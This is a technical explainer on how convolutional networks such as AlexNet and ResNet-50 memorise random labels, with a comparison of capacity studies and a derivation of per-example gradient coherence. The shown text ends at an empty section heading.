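# How convolutional networks memorise random labels, and what the agreement between per-example gradients shows about overfitting

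## Background: training, overfitting and the two networks

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images. It passes a picture through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". Engineers train it on labelled images, then test it on images they held back. The same network, trained the same way, can memorise one dataset and generalise on another. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the true labels with random ones, and the networks they tried fitted those too. Since the network's size and the training method are the same in both cases, neither can explain on its own why a network generalises.

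In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) proposed an explanation based on what they call coherence, the extent to which different training examples push the network's parameters in the same direction. To follow it, readers need to know what a single training example contributes to a training step.

### Training by gradient descent

The parameters of a network, or weights, are the numbers that determine what each layer computes from its input. The full list, written w, usually has millions of entries. For a given image, the network with parameters w assigns a probability p to the correct class. The usual loss on that image, the cross-entropy, is −log p, which is zero when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. A network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of about 2.3 (log 10) with ten classes and about 6.9 (log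 1000) with a thousand. Training adjusts w to lower the average loss over the training images.

The per-example gradient gᵢ(w) is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the parameters w. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If an entry is positive, a small decrease in its parameter lowers the loss on that example.

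Gradient descent averages these vectors and takes a small step against the average. With m examples, the average gradient at step t is

g(wₜ) = (1/m) · [g₁(wₜ) + g₂(wₜ) + … + gₘ(wₜ)]

and the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · g(wₜ),

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Suppose that for one parameter two images have gradient entries of 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, and with η = 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.03. If the entries are 0.3 and −0.3 they cancel and the parameter stays where it is, although either image alone would have moved it. In plain gradient descent this averaging is the only place where the examples interact.

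Averaging over a million images before every step would be very slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small sample of the training set, called a mini-batch, for each step. The mini-batch gradient estimates the gradient over the full set, and the estimate improves as the batch grows (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*). An epoch is one pass through all the training images.

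### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the smaller one, which has 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels square, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. The 2012 contest version of ImageNet, which researchers generally use, has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The contest organisers kept a further test set on their own server, so "test accuracy" on ImageNet usually means accuracy on the validation images.

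CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in scale, which affects how to interpret the results. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. With mini-batches of 256, an epoch takes about 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and about 5,000 on ImageNet.

### Overfitting and memorisation

Training accuracy is the share of training images for which the network gives the dataset's label the highest probability. Test accuracy is the same share for images outside the training set. The generalisation gap is the difference in accuracy or loss between the training data and unseen data.

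The gap should be read alongside the accuracies themselves. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on ImageNet with its true labels and no added safeguards against overfitting, it reached 99.53% accuracy on the training images and 59.80% on the test images. The network overfitted, with a gap of almost 40 points, but it also generalised, since its test accuracy was some 600 times chance. An untrained network has no gap because it does equally badly on both sets of images.

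Overfitting means that a network has fitted peculiarities of its training set that do not recur elsewhere, so it performs better on the training set than on the test set. Memorisation means fitting training examples in a way that does not help on unseen examples. Overfitting can be seen in the gap between training and test performance, whereas memorisation concerns how the network came to fit a particular example, which is much harder to observe. If a network correctly classifies a training photograph of a goldfish, we cannot tell from its accuracy whether it used features common to goldfish or a detail peculiar to that picture.

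In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) define memorisation operationally, as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. Informally, the idea is that brute-force memorisation doesn't use patterns that several examples share. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe much the same idea as fitting examples "on a 'case-by-case' basis". The operational definition is a reasonable working one, but it leaves open how much of the behaviour on noise also occurs on real photographs.

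A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. The two networks described next are heavily over-parameterised on ImageNet, yet they classify new photographs far better than chance. This contrasts with the traditional view, as Arpit and colleagues summarise it, that a model with that much capacity can memorise each example and will therefore overfit and generalise poorly.

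### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced the network now known as AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones.

A convolutional layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that the layer applies at every position of its input. Because a filter's weights are the same at every position, one that responds to vertical edges, for example, can detect them anywhere in the picture. In a dense, or fully connected, layer, every output unit has a separate weight for every input. Between layers, the network replaces negative values with zero. After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers, it also shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The three dense layers have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000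 units, with one unit in the last layer for each class.

Because convolutional layers share weights, they need far fewer parameters than dense layers. The connections between AlexNet's two layers of 4,096 units alone take 4,096 × 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million. In *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky (2014) estimated that the convolutional layers in networks of this period hold roughly 5% of the parameters and do 90 to 95% of the computation, while the dense layers hold the other 95% of the parameters. The same note describes a slightly simplified AlexNet, which the PyTorch library has adopted as its standard version. According to PyTorch's *alexnet* page, it has 61,100,840 parameters, or about 48 for every ImageNet training image. This imbalance between layers matters when someone measures a property over the whole network, because the dense layers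 can hide what happens in the convolutional ones.

Krizhevsky and colleagues said in a presentation that their network "overfits a lot". To reduce overfitting, they trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in the two hidden dense layers at each step. Such measures are called regularisation. Experiments on memorisation usually leave them out to observe what the network and SGD do without them.

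The name AlexNet is also used for much smaller networks. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues built a "small Alexnet" with two convolutional layers, two hidden dense layers of 384 and 192 units, and a ten-way output. It has 1,387,786 parameters, about one forty-fourth as many as the full network, so findings about one may not hold for the other. Chatterjee and Zielinski measured gradients in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet-sized data.

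### ResNet-50 and batch normalisation

By 2015 researchers wanted much deeper networks, but He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that an ordinary 34-layer network did worse on ImageNet than an 18-layer one. The deeper network also had higher error on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, it could have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and using the extra ones to pass their input on unchanged, but SGD failed to find parameters that good.

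Their remedy was the skip connection. Where an ordinary block of layers turns its input x into some output F(x), a residual block produces

y = F(x) + x.

Each block adds its input to F, the output of its layers. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to shrink F towards zero, which is easier than making several layers reproduce their input exactly.

ResNet-50 is the fifty-layer member of this family. It starts with a convolutional layer of 64 filters, each 7 pixels square, followed by sixteen residual blocks of three convolutional layers each. The network then averages each of its final 2,048 feature maps to a single number, and a dense layer turns these numbers into scores for the 1,000 classes. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists 25,557,032 parameters, about 20 per training image. Nearly all of them are in the convolutions, and the dense layer has only about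 2 million, or 8%. ResNet-50 is much deeper than AlexNet but has fewer than half as many parameters.

Another difference is batch normalisation, the technique of Ioffe and Szegedy, which He and colleagues applied after every convolution. AlexNet as published in 2012 predates it. During training, batch normalisation takes each activation (the value of one unit for one image) and compares it with the values of the same unit across the current mini-batch. If the batch has mean μ and variance σ² for that unit, an activation x becomes

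x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, so the network can still learn a suitable scale. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are computed over all positions in the image as well as over the batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics, so its output for an image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

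Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation to make training faster and more stable. It complicates the study of per-example gradients, because the loss on one photograph, and therefore its gradient, depends on the other photographs in its mini-batch. Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a network with batch normalisation has no well-defined per-example gradients, so they had to estimate coherence in ResNet-50 from the gradients of whole mini-batches.

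### Random labels and random pixels

Experimenters can break the link between images and labels by changing either the labels or the images. Using random labels leaves the images unchanged and gives each one a class drawn at random. The labels are drawn once, before training, so each image has the same label in every epoch and the network has a fixed target to fit. With partly corrupted labels, each image gets a random class with some probability p and otherwise keeps its true label, so the data still contain a real pattern along with the noise.

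A label drawn at random will sometimes be the true class. On CIFAR-10, about 5,000 of the 50,000 random training labels are correct, and a corruption level of 50% leaves about 55% of labels correct. Removing these chance matches would be a mistake. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that if a random label could never be the true one, the label "cat" would imply that the picture does not show a cat. Features useful for recognising cats would then help to predict the label, and memorising would no longer be the only way to fit the data.

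In random-pixel experiments, noise replaces the photographs. Zhang and colleagues made this noise either by scrambling each image's pixels in a different order or by drawing new pixel values from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the real images. Keeping the original labels makes little difference, because the noise gives no clue to any label. The same researchers also tried shuffled pixels, a milder change in which one fixed scrambling applies to every image, so the link between image and label survives. "Random" can refer to the labels or the images. The best-known result of Zhang and colleagues concerns real photographs with random labels, while the "random" ImageNet of Chatterjee and Zielinski consists of noise images.

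In neither case can a network learn anything that would help it label new images. But photographs with random labels still have edges, textures and objects in common. A filter that detects edges helps to tell photographs apart, so it can help fit many examples at once, even though their labels are random. Noise images don't have such features in common. An explanation of memorisation based on what examples have in common should therefore distinguish between the two cases.

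Arpit and colleagues found some evidence of that difference. They trained a small dense network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, some examples were reliably easy and others reliably hard. On noise images, the error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would produce if all the examples were equally difficult. The error rates for photographs with random labels did not fit what chance would produce, which the researchers took as a sign that the network was making some use of shared patterns. This evidence is indirect and concerns only the very start of training.

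A network may not fit images entirely independently of each other, even when they are noise. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained a three-layer convolutional network on subsets of CIFAR-10 and counted the epochs it needed to reach 95% training accuracy. With batch size and learning rate fixed, the count fell as the training set grew, even for random pixels. Their fitted curve has the form a + b/n for n examples, which for random pixels gives roughly 53 epochs with 3,125 images and 31 with 50,000. Attri and Guth interpret this as a positive interaction between examples, whose cause they could not identify. Multiplying the curve by n gives the total number of image presentations, which is a fixed 75,000 or so plus a constant number per image. The fixed part was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. Perhaps the network needs a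 certain number of steps to get started whatever the data, and a larger training set supplies more of them per epoch.

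## How fully different architectures fit random labels

The ability to fit random labels can mean that a network reaches 100% training accuracy on a given dataset, that it can fit many examples per parameter, or that it needs few epochs to fit them. Discussions of memorisation often conflate these measures, but a network can do well on one and poorly on another. Two networks may both fit all of CIFAR-10 while one takes far longer, and a network that quickly fits 10,000 images may never fit 50,000.

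### Whether a network fits at all

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels: their small AlexNet, a small Inception with batch normalisation, the same Inception without it, and two multilayer perceptrons, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and one with three such layers. Inception is a convolutional design that applies filters of several sizes side by side, while multilayer perceptrons have only dense layers. The researchers changed only the labels, keeping the learning rate and its schedule the same as for the true labels. The results below come from runs without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

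| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.00% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.00% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.00% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
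| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

The small AlexNet failed to fit about 90 of its 50,000 random labels and the one-layer perceptron about 330, a difference too small to rank the networks by. When trained on real labels, the networks differ far more, classifying between 50% and 86% of new photographs correctly (last column). At this scale, then, knowing how well a network fits random labels is almost no help in predicting how well it generalises.

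On ImageNet the same researchers tested only Inception V3. It reached 99.53% training accuracy on the true labels and 95.20% on random ones, where it got roughly 61,000 of the 1.28 million images wrong. They had not tuned any settings for the random labels and thought that tuning would probably close the gap. Accuracy on random labels fell to 87.81% with weight decay, and was 91.18% with both weight decay and dropout. The improvement from adding dropout is odd, since dropout normally makes a training set harder to fit, but a difference of a few points probably means little with one figure per setting and no tuning.

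Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, so every training step also pulls the weights slightly towards zero. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the perceptrons still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay, but the small AlexNet failed to converge. The same AlexNet with the same kind of penalty reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. Batch normalisation might account for Inception's success, because it cancels the effect of any overall shrinking of a layer's weights, but the plain perceptrons fitted the random labels without it. The result does show that AlexNet's ability to fit random labels depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

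They also varied the share of corrupted labels from none to all. Their networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level, but as the share increased, the test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. A network can evidently learn whatever real pattern remains in the labels while also fitting the wrong ones.

Later work extended the result to residual networks. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached perfect training accuracy on random labels for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a four-layer perceptron, a nine-layer convolutional network and a version of ResNet-18 until each had fitted nearly all of its partly random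 labels. With 50% label noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 41.0% for the perceptron, 55.7% for the convolutional network and 58.5% for the ResNet. With 90% noise, the perceptron did best at 25.6%, and the other two both scored about 17%. The three networks had fitted their training sets about equally well, so the differences in test accuracy come from what they learned while fitting them.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* reports that ResNet-18 had only partly memorised the permuted labels of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, after 1,000 epochs. The training methods were similar to those that had worked on CIFAR-100. The number of images can't be the whole reason, because Inception V3 fitted 95% of a much larger set. Incomplete fitting in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that an architecture can't fit random labels.

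### Why fitting starts sooner on noise images

When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception on CIFAR-10, the loss began to fall sooner on noise images than on photographs with random labels, even though noise lacks the edges and textures that might be expected to make photographs easier to memorise.

On photographs with random labels, the loss hardly falls at first. The labels are unrelated to anything the network computes from the images, so its errors are large. But the labels stay fixed, and after several passes through the data the network begins to fit them and the loss falls quickly.

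Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network starts fitting noise images more easily because they lie further from each other than photographs of the same class do. Two photographs of ships on blue water may have very similar pixel values. If their random labels are "frog" and "truck", the network has to magnify a small difference between them enough to give different answers. This problem does not arise with noise images, because almost all pairs are about equally far apart and none are close. After cropping, each image in these experiments had 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, and the squared distance between two Gaussian noise images is a sum over all of them. The random variations in so many independent terms mostly cancel, so the squared distance typically varies by about 3%.

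Zhang and colleagues offered this as a guess and did not test it, for example by varying how far apart the images were. But it fits a result on capacity from other researchers, discussed in the next part.

### How many examples a network can fit per parameter

In principle, a network needs surprisingly few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n different examples with d input values each. The construction is short. Choose a vector a for which the products a·x₁, …, a·xₙ all differ, and number the examples so that these products increase. Then place a threshold just below each one:

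b₁ < a·x₁ < b₂ < a·x₂ < … < bₙ < a·xₙ.

The network computes

c(x) = w₁ · max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

Only the first hidden unit is active on example 1, so w₁ alone determines the output there and can be set to give the desired value. Only the first two units are active on example 2, so once w₁ is set, w₂ can give the desired value there, and so on up to wₙ. The parameters are the n output weights, the n thresholds and the d entries of a.

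For ImageNet at the resolution Inception V3 uses, the formula gives about 2.8 million weights. ResNet-50 has nine times as many parameters, and AlexNet has more than twenty times as many. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist in a specially built network, whose structure is quite different from that of AlexNet or ResNet-50. It gives no reason to think that SGD would find such weights. There is even less theory for convolutional networks. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) identifies only one earlier theorem, from 2018, on how many examples they can memorise, and that theorem depends on an assumption about the patches that make up the images.

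In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a network fits perfectly under a given training procedure. They first trained the network on a small random sample. If it reached 100% training accuracy, they reset it to new random weights and trained it on a larger, newly drawn sample. They continued until the network failed, then repeated the failed run three times with different random seeds in case the failure was due to chance. Lowering the accuracy requirement from 100% to 98% made no significant difference.

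A run may also fail because the experimenter stopped it too early. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore accept a run as finished only when the gradient over all the examples is close to zero, the average loss has not fallen for ten epochs, and the Hessian has no eigenvalue below −0.01. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A clearly negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so that training had stalled at a saddle point and could still improve. These checks are stricter than those in most work on random labels, although the researchers set the gradient threshold by hand for each type of network.

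Most of the experiments used 20 million ImageNet-style images in ten classes, produced by a generative model. With random labels, both convolutional networks and perceptrons fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With correct labels, only the convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters.

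Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per parameter than either perceptrons or vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and combine information across all of them). They also do better on correct labels, which is expected because they generalise well on photographs, so what they learn from some images helps them classify others. Random labels leave nothing to generalise, so the advantage there seems to come from the architecture itself. Adding layers also raised capacity more per parameter than widening them, even on random labels.

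The same researchers also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. This lowered the capacity of convolutional networks, which rely on neighbouring pixels being related, but did not change that of perceptrons. Replacing the images with Gaussian noise raised the capacity of both above its level for photographs with random labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute this to noise images lying far apart in high dimensions, which makes them easy to separate. Zhang and colleagues had given much the same reason for the early start on noise.

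The number of classes also mattered. As they merged CIFAR-100's classes at random into fewer classes, correct labels became easier to fit but random labels became harder. Their explanation is that with few classes, a network has to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike. This is one reason to be cautious about applying random-label results from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to ImageNet, which has a thousand.

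Weight decay reduced effective model complexity, which is at least consistent with the trouble Zhang and colleagues had with AlexNet. On correct labels, SGD fitted more images than full-batch gradient descent, although many researchers think its randomness limits overfitting. This advantage disappeared on random labels.

The difference between a network's capacity on correct labels and on random labels is a better guide to how well it generalises than its capacity on random labels alone, which is not predictive. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated the percentage increase in effective model complexity when correct labels replaced random ones, for various configurations of convolutional networks and perceptrons. The larger the increase, the smaller the generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for perceptrons.

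Capacity for correct labels correlates strongly with generalisation, but it may simply be another sign of generalisation rather than an explanation for it. A network that generalises well already classifies many of the added images correctly before it has trained on them, so it can fit a larger correctly labelled set. The finding still rules out the simple view that a network generalises only if it is unable to fit noise. The better networks differ from the others in how many more images they can fit when the labels follow a pattern than when they are random.

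Attri and Guth studied capacity by varying the width of one small network. The basic network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 channels and a dense hidden layer of 256 units. They multiplied all four widths by factors from 1/16 to 8 and trained each version on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The images had true labels, had random labels, or were replaced with random pixels. Each run ended at 100% training accuracy or after 100 epochs.

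They also compared two training policies. Under the fixed policy, the batch size was 108 and the learning rate 0.01 for every training set, so larger sets took more steps per epoch. Under the scaled policy, both grew in proportion to the training set, up to a batch size of 1,728 and a learning rate of 0.16, which kept the number of steps per epoch about constant. There were 240 runs, one for each combination.

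For each kind of data, the width a network needed grew with the size of the training set, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. Attri and Guth call these lines memorisation capacity frontiers. The lines had the following slopes.

| Training data | Slope, fixed policy | Slope, scaled policy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

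A slope of 0.4 means that fitting twice as many images requires about 1.3 times the width. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, because most of the weights connect one widened layer to another. At a slope of 0.5, the parameters would therefore grow in proportion to the images, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found. The slope for random labels is close to 0.5, so the two studies broadly agree on how capacity scales.

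The two studies disagree about noise images. Attri and Guth found random pixels the most demanding of the three, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found noise easier to fit than photographs with random labels. The stopping rule may explain the difference. Attri and Guth counted a run as a failure if it had not finished within 100 epochs, and they describe training on random pixels as irregular and sometimes unstable. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues let each run continue until it reached a minimum of the loss. If the stopping rule is the reason, the frontier for random pixels partly reflects how hard the training was. The two studies also used different networks and image sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

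### How long fitting takes

Zhang and colleagues reported that random labels lengthen training only by a small constant factor. Attri and Guth describe the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy with the curve t₉₅(n) = a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. For the version of their network with four times the basic width, trained under the fixed policy, a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, and b was between 72,000 and 78,000 for all three. With b = 75,000, the curve gives about 34 epochs for true labels and 59 for random labels at 3,125 images, and about 12 and 36 at 50,000. On the full training set, random labels took about three times as long as true ones.

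The fall from 34 epochs to 12 with true labels is expected, because each additional photograph of a frog helps the network classify the others. With random labels, the number of epochs also fell as the training set grew, from 59 to 36, even though an additional image carries no information about the label of any other. Random pixels gave a similar result. The number of epochs, and so of presentations per image, would have stayed the same if the network stored each image separately, and would have risen if the images competed for space in the weights.

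Part of the fall may be due to the fixed start-up period of about 75,000 presentations, or around 700 steps with batches of 108. In that case, the other images would help only by adding training steps.

The scaled policy holds the number of steps per epoch constant, but this doesn't settle the matter. Compared with the other policy, it raises the learning rate by the same factor by which it reduces the steps, so the product of the two over an epoch is the same under both. If getting started depends on that product, the number of epochs should fall equally under both policies. Attri and Guth did see a fall under both, with slightly higher counts under the scaled policy. With random pixels under the scaled policy, however, the benefit disappeared at the larger training sets, and the network did not finish fitting within 100 epochs. A run with larger batches but an unchanged learning rate would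 be more informative.

Attri and Guth suggest that future work test whether the alignment of gradients between examples can explain the fall. If a step that lowers the loss on one noise image also tends to lower it on others, fitting the images together would take fewer presentations than fitting them separately. Their curve also warrants caution because each point comes from a single run, and they present the formula as a description of their data, not as a general law.

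In another experiment, they trained 20 copies of the network from different starting weights on the same random labels. The copies came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen photographs they disagreed more and more while each became more confident. This is evidence against the idea that memorising networks label a new image by copying the label of the most similar training image, because copies that judged similarity in the same way would agree on new images too. Gu and Tresp (2019) had already reached a similar result, which they summed up as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize" in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*.

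On noise images, the copies disagreed about as much as independent random guesses would. They disagreed somewhat less on photographs with random labels, so the structure that photographs share seems to have had some effect on all the copies.

### The effect of batch normalisation

ResNet-50 has batch normalisation and AlexNet does not, so its effect on memorisation matters when comparing them. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) trained five architectures, including ResNet-50, with and without batch normalisation. They gave wrong labels to between 5% and 30% of the images in four small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured what share of these labels each network had fitted after 200 epochs. In the main experiments, the networks with batch normalisation always fitted more of the wrong labels, and their loss on the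 mislabelled images fell much faster. At a learning rate ten times higher, they fitted more in 18 of 20 comparisons.

Their mathematical account starts from one unit of a network. Let h be its value for an image before normalisation, and let a simple classifier turn that value into an output z. Without batch normalisation,

z = a·h + c,

and with it,

z = a · [γ(h − μ)/σ + β] + c.

In the normalised version, a small change in h changes z by γ/σ times as much. The gradient with respect to the weights contains the same factor, so a training step is γ/σ times as large. Its effect on the output is multiplied by γ/σ again, for a total factor of (γ/σ)².

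A correction is necessary because an unusual image also shifts the mean and variance of its own batch, and this dampens its effect. For an outlier that lies t standard deviations from the mean in a batch of B images, the simplest form of the result is

speed-up = (γ/σ)² · κ², with κ = 1 − (1 + t²)/B.

With t = 5 and B = 256, κ is about 0.9. If γ is twice σ, the network then fits the outlier about 3.2 times as fast. Doan and colleagues also argue that γ/σ tends to rise when there are outliers to fit. Images the network still gets wrong raise γ, while σ depends mainly on the ordinary images, which make up most of the batch.

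The derivation covers one unit with a linear classifier and assumes that the network already classifies every other image in the batch correctly. It explains how batch normalisation could speed up the fitting of rare mislabelled images, but it does not directly describe training on entirely random labels, because every image is then an outlier in the relevant sense and there is no well-fitted majority to keep σ steady.

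The effect is also probably not limited to batch normalisation. Doan and colleagues found that other kinds of normalisation, which compute their statistics within a single image, also increased memorisation. In one test with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a vision transformer fitted 99.7% of the wrong labels with layer normalisation and only 25.9% without it. Such a large difference suggests that deep networks are hard to train without normalisation. But the effect remained when the researchers compared convolutional networks at equal numbers of steps or at equal test loss, so generally slower training may not fully explain it.

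Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network fitted 100% of its random labels with or without batch normalisation. What Doan and colleagues call greater memorisation capacity may therefore be mostly greater speed, since they measured it after a fixed number of epochs.

### AlexNet against ResNet-50

Most available comparisons between older plain networks and residual ones use networks other than AlexNet and ResNet-50. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021) compared VGG16 with ResNet101 in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*. Like AlexNet, VGG16 has convolutional layers followed by dense ones and no skip connections, but it is deeper. ResNet101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. VGG16 and ResNet101 both reached zero training error on random labels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

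The researchers then asked how complicated a function each network had ended up with. Around any one image, a network behaves approximately like a linear classifier. Szymanski and colleagues computed this classifier at each of N training images and measured how often each pair of classifiers gave the same answer on the sample. That yields an N × N table of similarities. From its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1 and written λ₁, …, λ_N, they calculated the conceptual capacity

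K = −(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + … + λ_N log₂ λ_N).

K is zero if all the linear classifiers agree everywhere, and high if the network uses many different ones. The network combines roughly 2^K independent classifiers.

Within each architecture, K was higher after training on random labels than on true ones, as one would expect if memorising takes a more complicated function. ResNet101 generally had a lower K than VGG16, but this does not show that residual networks memorise in a simpler way. Szymanski and colleagues warn against comparing K across architectures that may represent images very differently, and their results support the warning. When they trained both networks on true labels, VGG16 had the higher K and still did better on the test images.

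The experiment does not show which network fits random labels more easily, because the training settings differed. On CIFAR-10, ResNet101 had up to 600 epochs and batches of 512 images, while VGG16 had up to 400 epochs and batches of 128. If a run did not reach zero error in that time, the researchers started again with new random weights. They say from experience that ResNet101 is "more resistant to overtraining", but they give no measurement of this.

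AlexNet itself appears in two other studies. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* compares it with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with half the labels permuted, and treats all three as having memorised the permuted labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports very high training accuracy on shuffled labels for AlexNet and ResNet-18, but on different datasets. Both studies used ResNet-18 rather than ResNet-50, and they address whether the networks fit the labels without measuring capacity per parameter.

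Chatterjee and Zielinski come closest to a direct comparison. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with noise in place of the photographs, and also with random labels. ResNet-50 reached near-perfect training accuracy on the noise images, using plain SGD with batches of 4,096 images and no regularisation. But they aimed to compare the gradients on real and random data within each network. They used a learning rate of 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 0.01 for AlexNet, so any difference in how quickly the two networks fitted the data might be due to the learning rate as easily as the architecture.

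Nobody seems to have measured effective model complexity or fitting time for both ResNet-50 and AlexNet under matched conditions. Results on other networks suggest that ResNet-50 should fit more random labels per parameter, because it is deeper and nearly all of its parameters are in convolutional layers. Batch normalisation should also help it fit them faster. However, AlexNet has 2.4 times as many parameters, which could offset ResNet-50's advantage per parameter in the total number of images fitted. The evidence does not support an overall ranking, but it suggests that an inability to memorise in one network is unlikely to explain why the two networks' gradients differ on random data.

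## Measuring how far per-example gradients agree

Two training examples agree about a step, or change to the weights, if it lowers the loss on both. For small steps, the dot product of their gradients, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures this agreement. It is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and negative when they point in opposing directions. The dot product of a gradient g with itself is its squared length, ‖g‖².

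A dataset has too many pairs of examples to inspect one by one. To measure gradient agreement with a single number, Chatterjee and Zielinski start from how much one training step lowers the average loss.

### From loss reduction to coherence

Let g be the average of the per-example gradients g₁, …, gₘ. Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, and for a small learning rate η the average loss changes by about

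g · (−ηg) = −η‖g‖².

Since g is an average, its squared length is the sum of the dot products of all m² pairs of gradients, divided by m²:

‖g‖² = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ · gⱼ.

The loss falls in proportion to the mean dot product over all pairs of per-example gradients, including each gradient paired with itself. If all m gradients are the same vector u, this mean is ‖u‖². If they have the same length as u but are all at right angles to each other, only the m self-pairs contribute, so the mean is ‖u‖²/m and the loss falls m times more slowly.

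The mean dot product could itself serve as a measure of agreement, but it has no natural scale. Doubling the loss function doubles every gradient and quadruples the mean, even though the examples agree exactly as much as they did. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore divide it by an idealised reduction. Suppose each example could take a step down its own gradient, with its own copy of the weights. Its loss would fall by about η‖gᵢ‖², and the average fall would be η times the average squared length. Writing E for an average over examples, the ratio of the actual reduction to the idealised one is the coherence

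α = ‖E[g]‖² / E[‖g‖²].

The learning rate cancels, and so does any constant that multiplies the loss.

Coherence can't be negative, because it is a ratio of squared lengths. It can't exceed 1 either, because the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean is

E[‖gᵢ − g‖²] = E[‖gᵢ‖²] − ‖g‖²,

and an average of squares is never below zero. Coherence reaches 1 only if every gradient equals the mean, in length as well as direction. Two gradients that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 3 have a mean of length 2 and an average squared length of 5, so their coherence is 4/5. Coherence is 0 when the gradients cancel exactly, as they do at a minimum of the average loss. If every gradient is zero the ratio is 0/0, and Chatterjee and Zielinski set it to 0.

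For gradients at right angles to each other, all the products between different examples vanish. This leaves

‖g‖² = (1/m²) · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = (1/m) · E[‖gᵢ‖²],

so α = 1/m, the orthogonal limit. It is easiest to picture with gradients of equal length, but the derivation never uses that, and the result holds for any lengths.

### Reading m-coherence

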